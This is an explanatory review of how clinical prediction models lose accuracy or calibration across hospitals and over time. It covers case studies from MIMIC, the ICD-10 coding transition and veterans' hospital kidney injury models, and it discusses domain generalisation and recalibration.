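# Distribution shift across hospitals and over time in clinical prediction models, and what domain generalisation can do about it

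## How a hospital prediction model is built and why its data change

A clinical prediction model uses a patient's existing hospital data to estimate how likely a particular event is, such as death in intensive care, readmission within thirty days, kidney injury, or sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Doctors have long used simple models that score patients with points they can add up at the bedside. Many newer models are built with machine learning, in which a computer program works out the scoring rule from past cases. Their inputs come from the electronic health record (EHR), a hospital's digital record of a patient's diagnoses, tests, drugs, measurements and notes.

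Any such model depends on future records resembling past ones, but in hospitals they often differ, because patients, record-keeping and treatment vary from place to place and from year to year. *Distribution shift* is a difference between a model's training data and the data on which a hospital later uses it. Medical journals often call it "dataset shift". A *domain* is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital, one country or one span of years, so the same hospital can count as one domain in 2010 and another in 2019.

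### From a patient's record to an alarm

Developers first choose the moment of prediction, which determines what information the model may use. In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) set it at four hours after admission to an intensive care unit (ICU). They used MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from one Boston hospital, and predicted four outcomes, with time counted from hour four: death in hospital within seven days, a stay of more than three days, the start of invasive ventilation (a breathing machine connected through a tube in the windpipe) within 24 hours, and the onset of sepsis within seven days. For ventilation and sepsis, they excluded patients who already had the outcome at hour four.

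Preparing a patient's history takes more work, because a model needs its inputs, called features, in a fixed format, whereas one patient may have years of entries and another only a few hours. Guo and colleagues divided each history into five windows, from the first four hours in the unit back to everything more than 180 days old. For each window they recorded which diagnoses, procedures, prescriptions and laboratory tests appeared, except for diagnosis and procedure codes from the first four hours, which were not yet available. For measurements, they took each patient's mean, minimum and maximum and replaced each of these with the fifth of the training patients into which it fell. Every patient became a long row of zeros and ones, mostly zeros. The cut-points between the fifths stayed fixed after training, so if a laboratory later changes its equipment and typical readings rise, more patients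 fall into the top fifth even though the patients are no sicker.

Fitting the model means finding a function f that turns a patient's features x into a risk close to the actual outcome y. The usual method, *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), pools the data from all n training patients and picks the f that minimises the average error, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where ℓ is the penalty for each wrong prediction. The formula does not include the hospital or year a patient came from.

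The model outputs a number, and someone has to decide how high it must be before staff act on it. Version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, which the record-software company Epic Systems supplies to hospitals, is a typical example. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the software gives each patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. When the score reaches a threshold that the health system has chosen, an alert prompts the clinician to consider treatment. A hospital can also run the model in "silent" mode first, hiding the scores from staff, and compare them with what happens to the patients.

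### How researchers judge a model

At a given threshold, *sensitivity* is the share of patients with the outcome for whom the alarm sounds, and *specificity* is the share of patients without it for whom no alarm sounds. Two other measures summarise performance across all thresholds. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it; guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) combines sensitivity with precision, the share of alarms that are correct. It is useful when the outcome is rare, because guessing gives an AUPRC of about the outcome's frequency, or 0.03 if 3% of patients have it.

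AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. Doubling every predicted risk would leave the AUROC unchanged, so researchers also check *calibration*, the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk have the outcome. *Recalibration* uses local data to correct a model's predicted risks without retraining the whole model.

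An *in-distribution* test uses new patients from the training domains, and an *out-of-distribution* test uses patients from a domain not used in training. *External validation* is the established medical term for testing a finished model on patients from a place or period its developers did not use to build it.

A fall in accuracy between two such tests can mislead, because the newer patients may be harder to predict. To account for this, Guo and colleagues trained a second model on patients from 2017–2019, then compared it with their 2008–2010 model on other patients from 2017–2019. A comparison model trained on data from the test domain is called an *oracle*. The gap between it and the older model shows how much room the older model had to improve. Some computer scientists use the word more narrowly. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), "oracle"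 refers to choosing a model's settings with the help of test-domain data.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let X stand for a patient's features and Y for the outcome. The data of a domain follow a joint distribution P(X,Y), which gives the probability of every combination of the two. It splits into factors in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

P(Y|X) is the risk of the outcome for patients with given features, and P(X|Y) is the distribution of features among patients with a given outcome. The common kinds of shift differ in which factor of the joint distribution P(X, Y) changes.

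- Covariate shift: P(X) changes and P(Y|X) does not. The mix of patients or measurements is new, for instance older, but a patient with given values runs the same risk as before.
- Label shift: P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) does not. The outcome becomes more or less common, while patients with a given outcome look the same as before.
- Concept shift: P(Y|X) changes. The same recorded values come to mean a different risk, as they may after a hospital revises its treatment protocol.

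Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, add a fourth kind of shift, in which P(Y) stays the same but P(X|Y) changes, for example when new imaging equipment produces different images of the same disease. They also point out that several factors usually change at once in healthcare.

Label shift also changes the risk associated with given predictor values. Suppose 10% of patients develop sepsis at the training hospital and 2% at a new one, while septic and non-septic patients each look as they did before. The overall odds of sepsis fall from 1:9 to 1:49. By Bayes' rule, each patient's odds fall by the same factor, about 5.4, so a patient to whom the old model gives a 50% risk has a true risk of about 16%. The ranking of patients and the AUROC stay the same, but calibration gets worse. Label shift is the easiest shift to correct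 because the same factor applies to every patient. Under concept shift, the risk may rise for some patients and fall for others, so no single factor can correct the predictions.

### The same alarm at 10% and at 2%

Clinicians notice label shift mostly through false alarms. For example, each hospital might apply a model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity to 1,000 patients.

| | 10% have the outcome | 2% have the outcome |
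|---|---|---|
| Patients with the outcome | 100 | 20 |
| True alarms (80% of these) | 80 | 16 |
| Patients without the outcome | 900 | 980 |
| False alarms (10% of these) | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 80 of 170, or 47% | 16 of 114, or 14% |

The model has not changed, but staff at the second hospital answer about six false alarms for each true one. Real figures can be similar to those in the right-hand column. At three hospitals near Boston, Tuttle and colleagues found sepsis in 3.3% of 31,951 stays. With the alert threshold at 25, the Epic model had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6%, and 14.5% of its alerts were correct.

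The table assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in every group of patients, which is another form of the label-shift assumption. This assumption did not hold across age groups in the same study. Sepsis occurred in 7.0% of stays among patients over 69, and about 27% of alerts would have been correct if the overall sensitivity and specificity had applied to them. Specificity in this group was only 67.8%, presumably because many older patients without sepsis have abnormal readings for other reasons, and 13.7% of alerts were correct. A hospital with older patients therefore cannot work out its false-alarm burden from the prevalence of sepsis alone.

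### Where the changes come from

The factors of P(X,Y) describe a shift without identifying its cause, and the remedy often depends on the cause. Butler and colleagues illustrate this with an invented case in which a sepsis model fails at a second hospital. Investigators see that the input data are distributed differently there, treat this as covariate shift, and reweight the training patients to resemble the new ones, with little success. The actual cause is that the two hospitals use different monitoring equipment, which gives different readings for the same patient. The right remedy was to convert readings between the devices.

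For models built on health records, most causes of data change fall under the patient population, coding practice or the care pathway. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, groups them slightly differently, into changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behaviour. A new set of diagnosis codes counts as technology, while a payment rule that alters how doctors use the codes counts as behaviour. Technology also includes laboratory methods. Older tests for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, were positive almost only in heart attacks, while newer, more sensitive tests are positive in many conditions.

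**Patient population.** In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its Epic sepsis alert after nurses reported too many alarms in the first weeks of COVID-19. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports alert counts from four health systems, including Michigan's. Between the third week before the first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, the number of hospital patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, while daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

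Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the Michigan committee that made the decision, describe a concept shift in which a fever that used to point to bacterial sepsis now often came from a virus. Wong and colleagues note that hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which left a sicker group in the beds. This is covariate shift, and more alerts per patient would be the right response to it. Cancelled operations can raise the share of patients with alerts but not the total number of alerts, so newly admitted patients must account for much of the rise. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so it is unknown whether the alerts for these patients were correct.

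**Coding practice.** In October 2015 the United States moved from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases, the code list that hospitals use for diagnoses and billing. The number of available codes grew from 14,567 to 71,486. Ellis, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems*, followed the insurance claims of more than 18 million people across the change. Predictive models rarely use single codes; they use groups of them, and in two of three common grouping systems about one category in six abruptly rose or fell by at least 20%. In one system the heart attack category rose by 131.5%, although the insured population had hardly changed. The system had begun to count a milder type of heart attack in that category. A rival system had already been counting it there, so it showed no jump. For a model that used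 the heart attack category as a feature, the feature's meaning would have changed overnight while its name stayed the same.

Codes can also distort the outcome. In the *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, Finlayson and colleagues cite research on the years when Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, introduced new sepsis codes and payment groups. Recorded severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, while recorded mortality among sepsis patients fell. Hospitals had probably begun to apply the label to milder cases, since a sudden wave of real sepsis would not explain this pattern well. A model trained on the old labels would then have been predicting a different outcome from the one hospitals now recorded as sepsis.

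**Care pathway.** A health record contains what staff chose to measure. According to the review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, hospitals usually draw blood in the early morning so that results are ready for the ward round. A test at another hour often means that somebody was worried. Finlayson and colleagues cite a study in which the hour of the order predicted death better than the result did for up to 86% of laboratory tests. A model will readily learn to use the hour. If the hospital then adds the test to a standard set that doctors order for every admission, the hour no longer indicates concern, and the model may give high risks to patients nobody was worried about.

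Removing traces of staff behaviour from the features can make a model less accurate and less transferable. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues, 2025) used an earlier version of the MIMIC data to train models on patients admitted on weekdays and apply them to weekend admissions, for whom the pattern of testing is different. Ignoring the timing and choice of tests made predictions worse and less transferable. The paper's own model, which predicted the next test alongside the risk of death, transferred better. The study covered one hospital and a mild shift, so it does not settle what happens between hospitals with very different routines, but it is evidence against simply discarding this information.

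### What domain generalisation aims for

Suppose a developer has records from several hospitals and wants a model for another that has supplied none. *Domain generalisation* means training on several domains so that the model works on an unseen one, with no data from it. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give the goal a formal statement. Write R(f, d) for the average error of model f on patients from domain d. The developer should choose the f that minimises

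max R(f, d), taken over every domain d in D

where D contains the training domains and also related domains that nobody has yet observed. In short: make the worst error over all domains, including unseen ones, as small as possible.

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) minimises the average error over all training patients, so large hospitals count for more than small ones. Suppose 9,000 training patients come from one hospital and 1,000 from another. A model with an error rate of 5% at the large hospital and 25% at the small one has a pooled error of 7%, while a model with 10% at both has a pooled error of 10%. The first model is better under ERM, but the second is better under the worst-case goal because its highest error at either hospital is 10% rather than 25%.

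The unseen domains are the harder part, since nobody can calculate an error without data. Every method must therefore assume that something stays constant across domains, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz stress. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. In a hospital, X₁ might be the severity of an infection, Y the organ damage that follows, and X₂ the tests that doctors order in response. The noise in X₁ and in Y has the same variance, which is 10 in one training domain and 20 in the other, and X₂ copies Y with a small error of variance 1. The best prediction of Y from both variables puts a weight of 0.91 on X₂ in the first domain and 0.95 in the second, so ERM relies almost entirely on X₂. If the link between Y and X₂ breaks in a new domain, as it could when ordering habits change, the error has no upper limit. Only a rule that uses X₁ alone is unaffected by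 every such change.

The rule based on X₁ is safer, but it is much less accurate while the link holds. Its mean squared error in the two training domains is 10 and 20, against less than 1 for the rule that uses both variables. A hospital where the link never breaks would therefore accept an error more than ten times larger for no benefit. Much of the disagreement over domain generalisation in medicine is about how often the link breaks, and how badly. Algorithms designed to provide this safety, including that of Arjovsky and colleagues, try to find the stable relationships from the training domains themselves.

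The alternatives all ask for something from the hospital that will use the model.

| Approach | Data needed from the hospital of use | What happens to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Domain generalisation | None | Developers train it once, on several other domains |
| Domain adaptation | Some records, often without outcomes | Developers adjust it towards that hospital |
| Recalibration | Local outcomes | Only the predicted risks change |
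| Retraining at each hospital | Many records with outcomes | The hospital fits the model anew |

*Domain adaptation* means adjusting a model with some data, labelled or unlabelled, from the domain where it will be used. Guo and colleagues, for example, gave their adaptation methods data from between 100 and 1,500 patients from 2017–2019, without the patients' outcomes. This takes little effort, but Butler and colleagues note that privacy law can be an obstacle and that a model retrained on local patients might memorise personal information.

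Retraining at each hospital removes the difference between hospitals, provided there are enough cases to learn from. In Guo and colleagues' study, the Boston hospital had 7,161 usable patients for sepsis prediction in 2017–2019, of whom 10.6% (about 760) developed it. That is a major teaching hospital, and a small one would have far fewer cases. Local training also does not protect against later changes at the same hospital. *EHR foundation models* are a newer approach intended to reduce the amount of local data needed. Developers pretrain these large models on many patients' records without outcome labels, then adapt them to particular predictions.

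### Two public databases

Much of the research on these questions uses the same two US collections of intensive care records. One of them, eICU, was introduced in *The eICU Collaborative Research Database* (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) and holds 200,859 stays by 139,367 patients in 335 units at 208 hospitals. All the records date from 2014 and 2015 and come from a remote-monitoring service run by Philips. Pollard, Johnson and colleagues (2019) warn in *eICU Collaborative Research Database* that each type of data reached the database through a separate interface, and that where a hospital lacked an interface, the database has blanks even for measurements that staff took.

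MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care) comes from a single hospital outside the eICU programme, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Version 3.1 of MIMIC-IV covers 94,458 ICU stays between 2008 and 2022 (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024, *MIMIC-IV*). To protect privacy, its curators shifted every patient's dates and released only a three-year band for each patient, such as 2014–2016, so researchers can compare periods but cannot tell which year a patient was admitted.

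## One Boston hospital that replaced its record software

In 2008, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, the Boston hospital that supplies the data for MIMIC, switched the record software in its intensive care units from Philips's CareVue to iMDsoft's MetaVision. Almost everything that shifted at that moment was in the records, because the new software did not change who fell ill or how nurses took a pulse. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes the older version of the database, which covers 2001 to 2012 and so contains records from both systems.

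### From item 211 to item 220045

Each bedside measurement in MIMIC-III has a numeric item identifier, which a separate dictionary defines. According to MIMIC's *d items* page, the dictionary has 12,487 entries. Heart rate is item 211 in CareVue and item 220045 in MetaVision, and the two systems share no identifiers. CareVue also let staff type item names freely, so misspellings and synonyms created extra identifiers for the same measurement.

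Suppose a developer builds a model on the records from before 2008 and uses the identifiers as feature names. Column 211 is full of heart rates, and the model learns how the risk of death varies with them. Column 220045 is empty, so the model learns nothing from it. After the switch, heart rates go into column 220045 and column 211 is empty. To the model, a new patient with a heart rate of 140 looks like one whose heart rate nobody measured, because the reading is in a column the model gives no weight. The same happens to blood pressure, breathing rate and every other charted item.

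P(X) has changed so much that the old and new patient data do not overlap. Reweighting the training patients, a common remedy for covariate shift, needs some overlap, so it cannot work here.

### Training on past years and testing on later ones

In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) used the switch to test how well prediction models perform over time. The public release of MIMIC-III does not allow this test because its curators shifted each patient's dates by a random amount, to between 2100 and 2200, so the team obtained the true year of each admission under a special agreement.

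Nestor and colleagues took the first intensive care stay of each patient over 15, provided it lasted at least 36 hours, which gave 21,877 stays. The models used the first 24 hours of data to predict whether the patient would die in the unit (7.4% did) and whether the stay would exceed three days (47.1% did). The inputs were seven demographic features and 181 bedside measurements and laboratory results, averaged by the hour. More than 90% of the hourly values were missing. They carried the last reading forward and added two columns for each item, recording whether staff had measured it in that hour and the time since the last reading.

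They compared four kinds of model. Logistic regression adds up weighted features, and a random forest averages many decision trees. The other two, LSTM and GRU-D, are neural networks that process the hours in sequence, and GRU-D has a built-in way of handling gaps. Each model received the 181 items in up to four forms:

- Raw: every identifier is a separate feature.
- Compressed: principal component analysis, a statistical method for summarising many variables in a few, reduces the items to 68 combined features. GRU-D did not use this form, which has no gaps.
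- Automatic grouping: software matches each item's text label to concepts in the Unified Medical Language System, a large collection of medical vocabularies, and merges items that share a concept.
- Clinical grouping: experts sort the 181 items by hand into 68 concepts, convert the values to common units and average them. The white blood cell count, for instance, combines items 861, 1127 and 1542 from CareVue with item 220546 from MetaVision.

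Nestor and colleagues tried three training schedules: once, on data from 2001–2002 only; every year, on the previous year's data; and every year, on data from all earlier years. The table gives the AUROC for predicting death under the third schedule and under an ordinary random split. The largest fall is the difference in AUROC between 2003, the first test year, and the worst later year.

| Model | Features | Random split | Average over test years | Largest fall |
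|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Raw | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Logistic regression | Clinical groups | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | Raw | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| Random forest | Clinical groups | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | Raw | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| LSTM | Clinical groups | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | Raw | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| GRU-D | Clinical groups | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.07 |

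With raw features, the random forest lost 0.29 despite yearly retraining. If it started near its random-split level of 0.82, its worst year was barely better than guessing. Retraining could not prevent this because all the records from before the switch were in the old format. Most models were also slow to recover, presumably because seven years of CareVue records outnumbered the first MetaVision ones. Only GRU-D began to recover, after about two years of new data.

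Clinical grouping cut the random forest's loss to 0.06. The patients and the algorithm were the same, so roughly four fifths of the original loss came from how the measurements were named. Changes in charting habits may explain some of the rest. For example, staff began to record one blood pressure item far more often in 2004, four years before the software changed.

The automatic methods did less well. Compressed features gave worse results than raw ones. Automatic grouping helped logistic regression and GRU-D somewhat, but the random forest and the LSTM did not recover. An earlier MIT project had tried this kind of grouping on the same change of software, and MIT CSAIL's summary, *Predicting Adverse Events Across Changing Electronic Health Record Systems*, reports that it predicted both death and long stays better than raw items did. Both findings can be true, since automatic grouping can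 improve on raw identifiers and still fall short of a list made by clinicians.

AUROC fell less when the models predicted long stays. The random forest's largest fall was 0.10 with raw features and 0.03 with clinical groups, and GRU-D's AUROC fell by only 0.01 even with raw features. These models' average AUROCs were already low, between 0.60 and 0.69, so they had less room to fall.

Grouping did not remove the need to retrain. An earlier workshop paper, *Rethinking clinical prediction* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2018), reports that a random forest using clinical groups and trained only on 2001–2002 data reached an AUROC of 0.744 in 2012. The yearly retrained version in the later study averaged 0.85. The workshop paper also reports that the Glasgow Coma Scale, a bedside score of consciousness, predicted death on its own with an AUROC above 0.77 for as long as staff recorded it under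 the same identifier. Death in intensive care is therefore fairly easy to predict from a few strong signs, and grouping may do less to preserve the performance of a model that depends on many weak ones.

The raw-feature result is also a worst case, because a hospital would probably notice if heart rate stopped reaching a live model and would reconnect the input. It would be more likely to miss a change to one item among 181.

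### Why a random split hides the loss

Most research on MIMIC-III divided patients at random into training and test sets, so both sets contain CareVue and MetaVision patients. The model learns to use item 211 for some patients and item 220045 for others. This is an in-distribution test, but a hospital always applies a model to patients from after the training period.

A random split can also favour the wrong method. When the data were shuffled, compressed features raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.79 for logistic regression and from 0.70 to 0.75 for the LSTM. When the data were kept in time order, they did worse than raw features.

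Shift explains only part of the difference between the two tests. In the random split, each model was trained on half of the patients, about 10,900, whereas the model for 2003 was trained on only about 2,200 patients from 2001–2002. This may be why the LSTM with clinical groups scored 0.84 in the random split but averaged 0.77 over the test years, even though its inputs had kept their meaning.

According to Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2022), *MIMIC-III Clinical Database CareVue subset*, MIMIC-III preserved the season and the day of the week, which required hiding the year, and MIMIC-IV does the reverse so that researchers can study changes in practice. The subset holds CareVue patients who do not appear in MIMIC-IV, so researchers can combine the two without counting anyone twice. To build it, the MIMIC curators removed 6,636 people with later admissions. These people had all survived their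 earlier admissions, so deaths are overrepresented among the patients who remain. A researcher who compares the two periods with these data will find a label shift that this filter helped to create.

### The change of diagnosis codes in October 2015

On 1 October 2015, every US hospital switched from the ninth to the tenth revision of the diagnosis codes (ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM). As with MetaVision's item numbers, any model that relied on the old codes lost its inputs. Unlike the item numbers, the diagnosis codes had an official translation, the General Equivalence Mappings from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that runs Medicare.

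Translation is difficult because the new codes are more detailed. ICD-9-CM had one code, 174.9, for cancer at an unspecified site in a woman's breast. ICD-10-CM has separate codes for the right breast, the left breast and an unspecified side. The old record does not give the side, so a translator can only choose "unspecified". That code is therefore common in translated records and rare in new ones, where doctors record the side.

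Many codes have no simple counterpart. Among 24,008 diagnoses billed in Illinois in 2010 to Medicaid, the public insurer for people on low incomes, 36% of the code mappings were ambiguous or complex, according to *A narrative review of the impact of the transition to ICD-10*. For hospital procedures the figure was 55%, and another 5% had no mapping. The same review cites a study of Medicare inpatients in which recorded disease rates changed abruptly at the switch, ranging from a fall of 8.9% for irregular heart rhythms to a rise of 10.9% for psychoses. Ellis and colleagues found larger changes, of 20% or more, in one category in six. Their patients had employer insurance, which rarely bases its payments on recorded diagnoses, so billing incentives are unlikely to explain those changes.

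The effect on a model appears in Lee, Yin and Zhang (2023), *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records*. They used insurance claims from about 1.2 million people with coronary artery disease to predict heart failure and stroke. They translated old codes with the official mappings and kept only the first three characters, which would solve the breast cancer problem above. But the accuracy of a model trained on data up to the end of 2013 still declined gradually, then fell rapidly between October and December 2015. Records of chronic ischaemic heart disease, which is largely another name for coronary artery disease, roughly doubled after the switch. Every patient in the study already had the disease, so coding is the likely cause of the increase. The outcomes were also recorded diagnoses, so the switch may have changed who counted as a case as well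 as the model's inputs.

Lee and colleagues then gave more weight to earlier patients whose codes resembled those from the last three months of 2015, and tested the models on data from 2016 onwards. The gains were small. In predicting heart failure a year ahead, an LSTM's AUPRC rose from 0.573 to 0.587. Random guessing would give about 0.5, because the study had equal numbers of patients with and without the outcome.

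Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) found the same boundary in the Boston hospital's data. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, they trained a separate model to predict death in hospital for each year from 2008 to 2019 and tested each one on all twelve years. The data fell into two clusters, before and after the switch to ICD-10, and the models' performance split the same way, even though the study had merged the codes into a few dozen broad chapters. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the study could date each admission only to within a year, and any other change around 2015 would have produced the same two clusters.

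The new codes seem no less informative than the old ones. *An administrative data merging solution for dealing with missing data* describes a Canadian heart registry that uses hospital codes to fill gaps in its clinical data. Its model for predicting death had an AUROC of 0.784 when built with ICD-9-CM codes and 0.788 when built with ICD-10 codes. Accuracy falls when a model built on one version is applied to records in the other, so retraining should restore it once enough new records exist.

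### What a common vocabulary fixes

Nestor and colleagues' groups apply only to MIMIC, and another hospital would need its own clinicians to draw up a new list. Common vocabularies are meant to provide one list for all hospitals, and the best known is the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership (OMOP) Common Data Model. A hospital that adopts it copies its records into a fixed set of tables and translates each local code into a standard concept, so items 211 and 220045 would both become "heart rate". A model written for the standard concepts can then run at any hospital that has made the translation. Some newer models avoid the translation by using each item's text description instead of its code.

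The translation can introduce errors. *External validation of existing dementia prediction models on observational health data* reports an attempt to rebuild published models in OMOP databases and run them on data similar to those they were developed on. The researchers did not have to adapt the models to local codes, but they suspected that inaccurate mapping had lowered some results. They also noted that a change in regulations can make drug or procedure records appear or disappear from one day to the next, which no vocabulary can prevent.

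Variables with the same name may also come from different kinds of patients. In MIT OpenCourseWare's *Deep dive into clinical data*, slides for a 2019 course, the mean heart rate is 108.9 in the CareVue records and 87.4 in the MetaVision records. According to the notes for the same lecture, much of the difference comes from newborns, whose hearts beat faster and whose records are only in the CareVue data. Among adults, heart rates look similar in the two systems. Merging items 211 (CareVue) and 220045 (MetaVision) without checking ages would therefore show a shift unrelated to adult patients.

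The two Boston systems structured fluid intake so differently that the MIMIC-III curators left it in separate tables. Differences in care also remain after data are converted to common variables. In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2026) used nine intensive care databases that had been converted in this way, and treated the CareVue and MetaVision years as separate sources. They still list hospital drug policies, the frequency of blood tests and the absence of some variables as possible causes of shift.

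A model can also lose accuracy while the software stays the same. Guo and colleagues used only MetaVision records from the same hospital, and their sepsis model's AUROC still fell by up to 0.090 between 2008–2010 and 2017–2019, a period that includes the change of diagnosis codes.

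## Kidney injury models drifting in US veterans' hospitals

In Boston, new record software cut models off from their inputs, and they became much worse at ranking patients by risk. The change was slower and harder to notice in the hospitals of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). Nine years after training, kidney injury models there still ranked patients about as well as at the start, but they increasingly overestimated patients' risk.

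### Nine years on one year's training data

Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, studied models that predict hospital-acquired acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that begins after admission. They trained the models on VA admissions from 2003 and applied them, unchanged, to later admissions through 2012.

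*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes kidney injury models in US veterans' hospitals whose AUROC stayed at roughly 0.75, while every model overestimated risk by a growing margin. Over the same years, the share of admissions with kidney injury fell steadily from 7.7% to 6.2%. Patients also became older, more of them had a history of cancer or diabetes, and their use of various medications increased.

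The same group ran a companion study of death within 30 days of admission, *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality* (2018). A Vanderbilt University thesis, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, combines the two studies. Each study compared seven methods, including ordinary logistic regression, random forests and neural networks. Some were penalised regressions, which discourage large coefficients so that the model relies less on chance patterns. The L2 penalty, for example, shrinks all the coefficients towards zero.

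| | Kidney injury | Death within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Training admissions | 2003 | 2006 |
| Last test year | 2012 | 2013 |
| Ranking of patients | Held up for all methods | Held up for all methods |
| Calibration | Worsened for all methods | Worsened for all methods |
| Methods that drifted less | Random forest, neural network | Random forest, neural network, L2-penalised regression |
| Change linked to the differences between methods | Links between predictors and outcome | Mix of patients |

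In theory, a new mix of patients harms a model only if the model gives the wrong risk for some kinds of patient. Logistic regression usually assumes that each extra year of age adds the same amount to the log-odds. If the log-odds actually rise faster after 80, the fitted line suits the training patients on average but fits poorly when more patients are over 80. Random forests and neural networks can follow such a curve, which is probably why a changing mix of patients affected them less. The thesis concludes that hospitals should check and update regression models more often than machine learning models, though both kinds need it.

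### Why the ranking held while the risks went wrong

Suppose that better care halves the odds of kidney injury for everyone. A patient with a predicted risk of 20% has odds of 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. The odds should now be 0.125, which corresponds to a risk of 0.125/1.125 = 11.1%. The same calculation for other patients gives:

| Old prediction | Old odds | Halved odds | Correct risk now |
|---|---|---|---|
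| 5% | 0.053 | 0.026 | 2.6% |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.125 | 11.1% |
| 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 33.3% |
| 80% | 4 | 2 | 66.7% |

Every prediction in the first column is too high, but the order from top to bottom is the same in the last column, so the AUROC does not change.

How well a model ranks patients matters less to a hospital that acts at a fixed level of risk. If it gives extra monitoring to every patient above 10%, the halving of the odds means it now monitors patients whose real risk is as low as 5.3%. Staff do more work for less benefit, and they would not see this in the AUROC. Drift can also distort quality reviews, which often compare actual deaths with the number a model predicted. A model that predicts too many deaths makes care look better than it is. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which drift made quality evaluations misleadingly optimistic.

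Kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, a drop of about a fifth in the overall odds. The same drop would lower a predicted risk of 20% to 16.5%. The fall was probably steeper among patients with the same recorded characteristics, because the later patients were older and had more chronic disease.

The VA population looked less healthy even as cases of kidney injury fell, whereas pure label shift should have made it look healthier. The risk for a given patient must therefore have fallen, which is concept shift. It was a mild form, which seems to have lowered the risk for most patients at once without changing their ranking.

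Heart surgery in Great Britain and Ireland shows the same pattern. Van Calster and colleagues describe how EuroSCORE, a model of the risk of dying in hospital after such surgery, performed on 317,292 operations between 2001 and 2011. Observed mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6% because surgeons were operating on older patients and on more people with a recent heart attack. EuroSCORE predicted 1.4 times as many deaths as occurred at the beginning of the period and 2.7 times as many at the end, but its AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no downward trend.

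### Correcting one number, two numbers or the whole model

Because the order of patients was still right, much of the damage in these cases was open to a cheap repair. Statisticians work on the log-odds scale, on which multiplying everyone's odds by a constant becomes adding a constant. Let p be the old model's prediction, and let

L = ln(p / (1 − p))

For a logistic regression, L is the sum of an intercept and the weighted features, α + β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ. A hospital with recent outcomes can fit a new prediction p′ in three main ways.

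- **Correct the intercept:** ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a + L
- **Correct the intercept and slope:** ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a + bL
- **Refit:** ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = α′ + β′₁x₁ + … + β′ₖxₖ

The intercept correction adds the same number, a, to every patient's log-odds. The value of a is set so that the predicted risks add up to the number of outcomes that occurred. When the odds have halved, a is ln(0.5), or −0.69.

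The slope b corrects predictions that are too extreme or not extreme enough. With a = 0 and b = 0.5, a prediction of 80% becomes 66.7%, 20% becomes 33.3%, and 50% does not change. As long as b is positive, adjusting a and b cannot change the order of patients or the AUROC. Only refitting can, because it can change the features' weights relative to one another.

*External validation of models for predicting cumulative live birth* illustrates the difference by giving a model's coefficients before and after each update. The model estimates a couple's chance of having a baby over several cycles of in vitro fertilisation (IVF). The table shows a few of its terms.

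| Term | Original | Intercept corrected | Intercept and slope corrected | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −0.995 | −0.983 | −1.193 | −1.775 |
| Each year of infertility | −0.029 | −0.029 | −0.022 | −0.016 |
| Sperm injected into the egg, versus standard IVF | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.161 | −0.006 |
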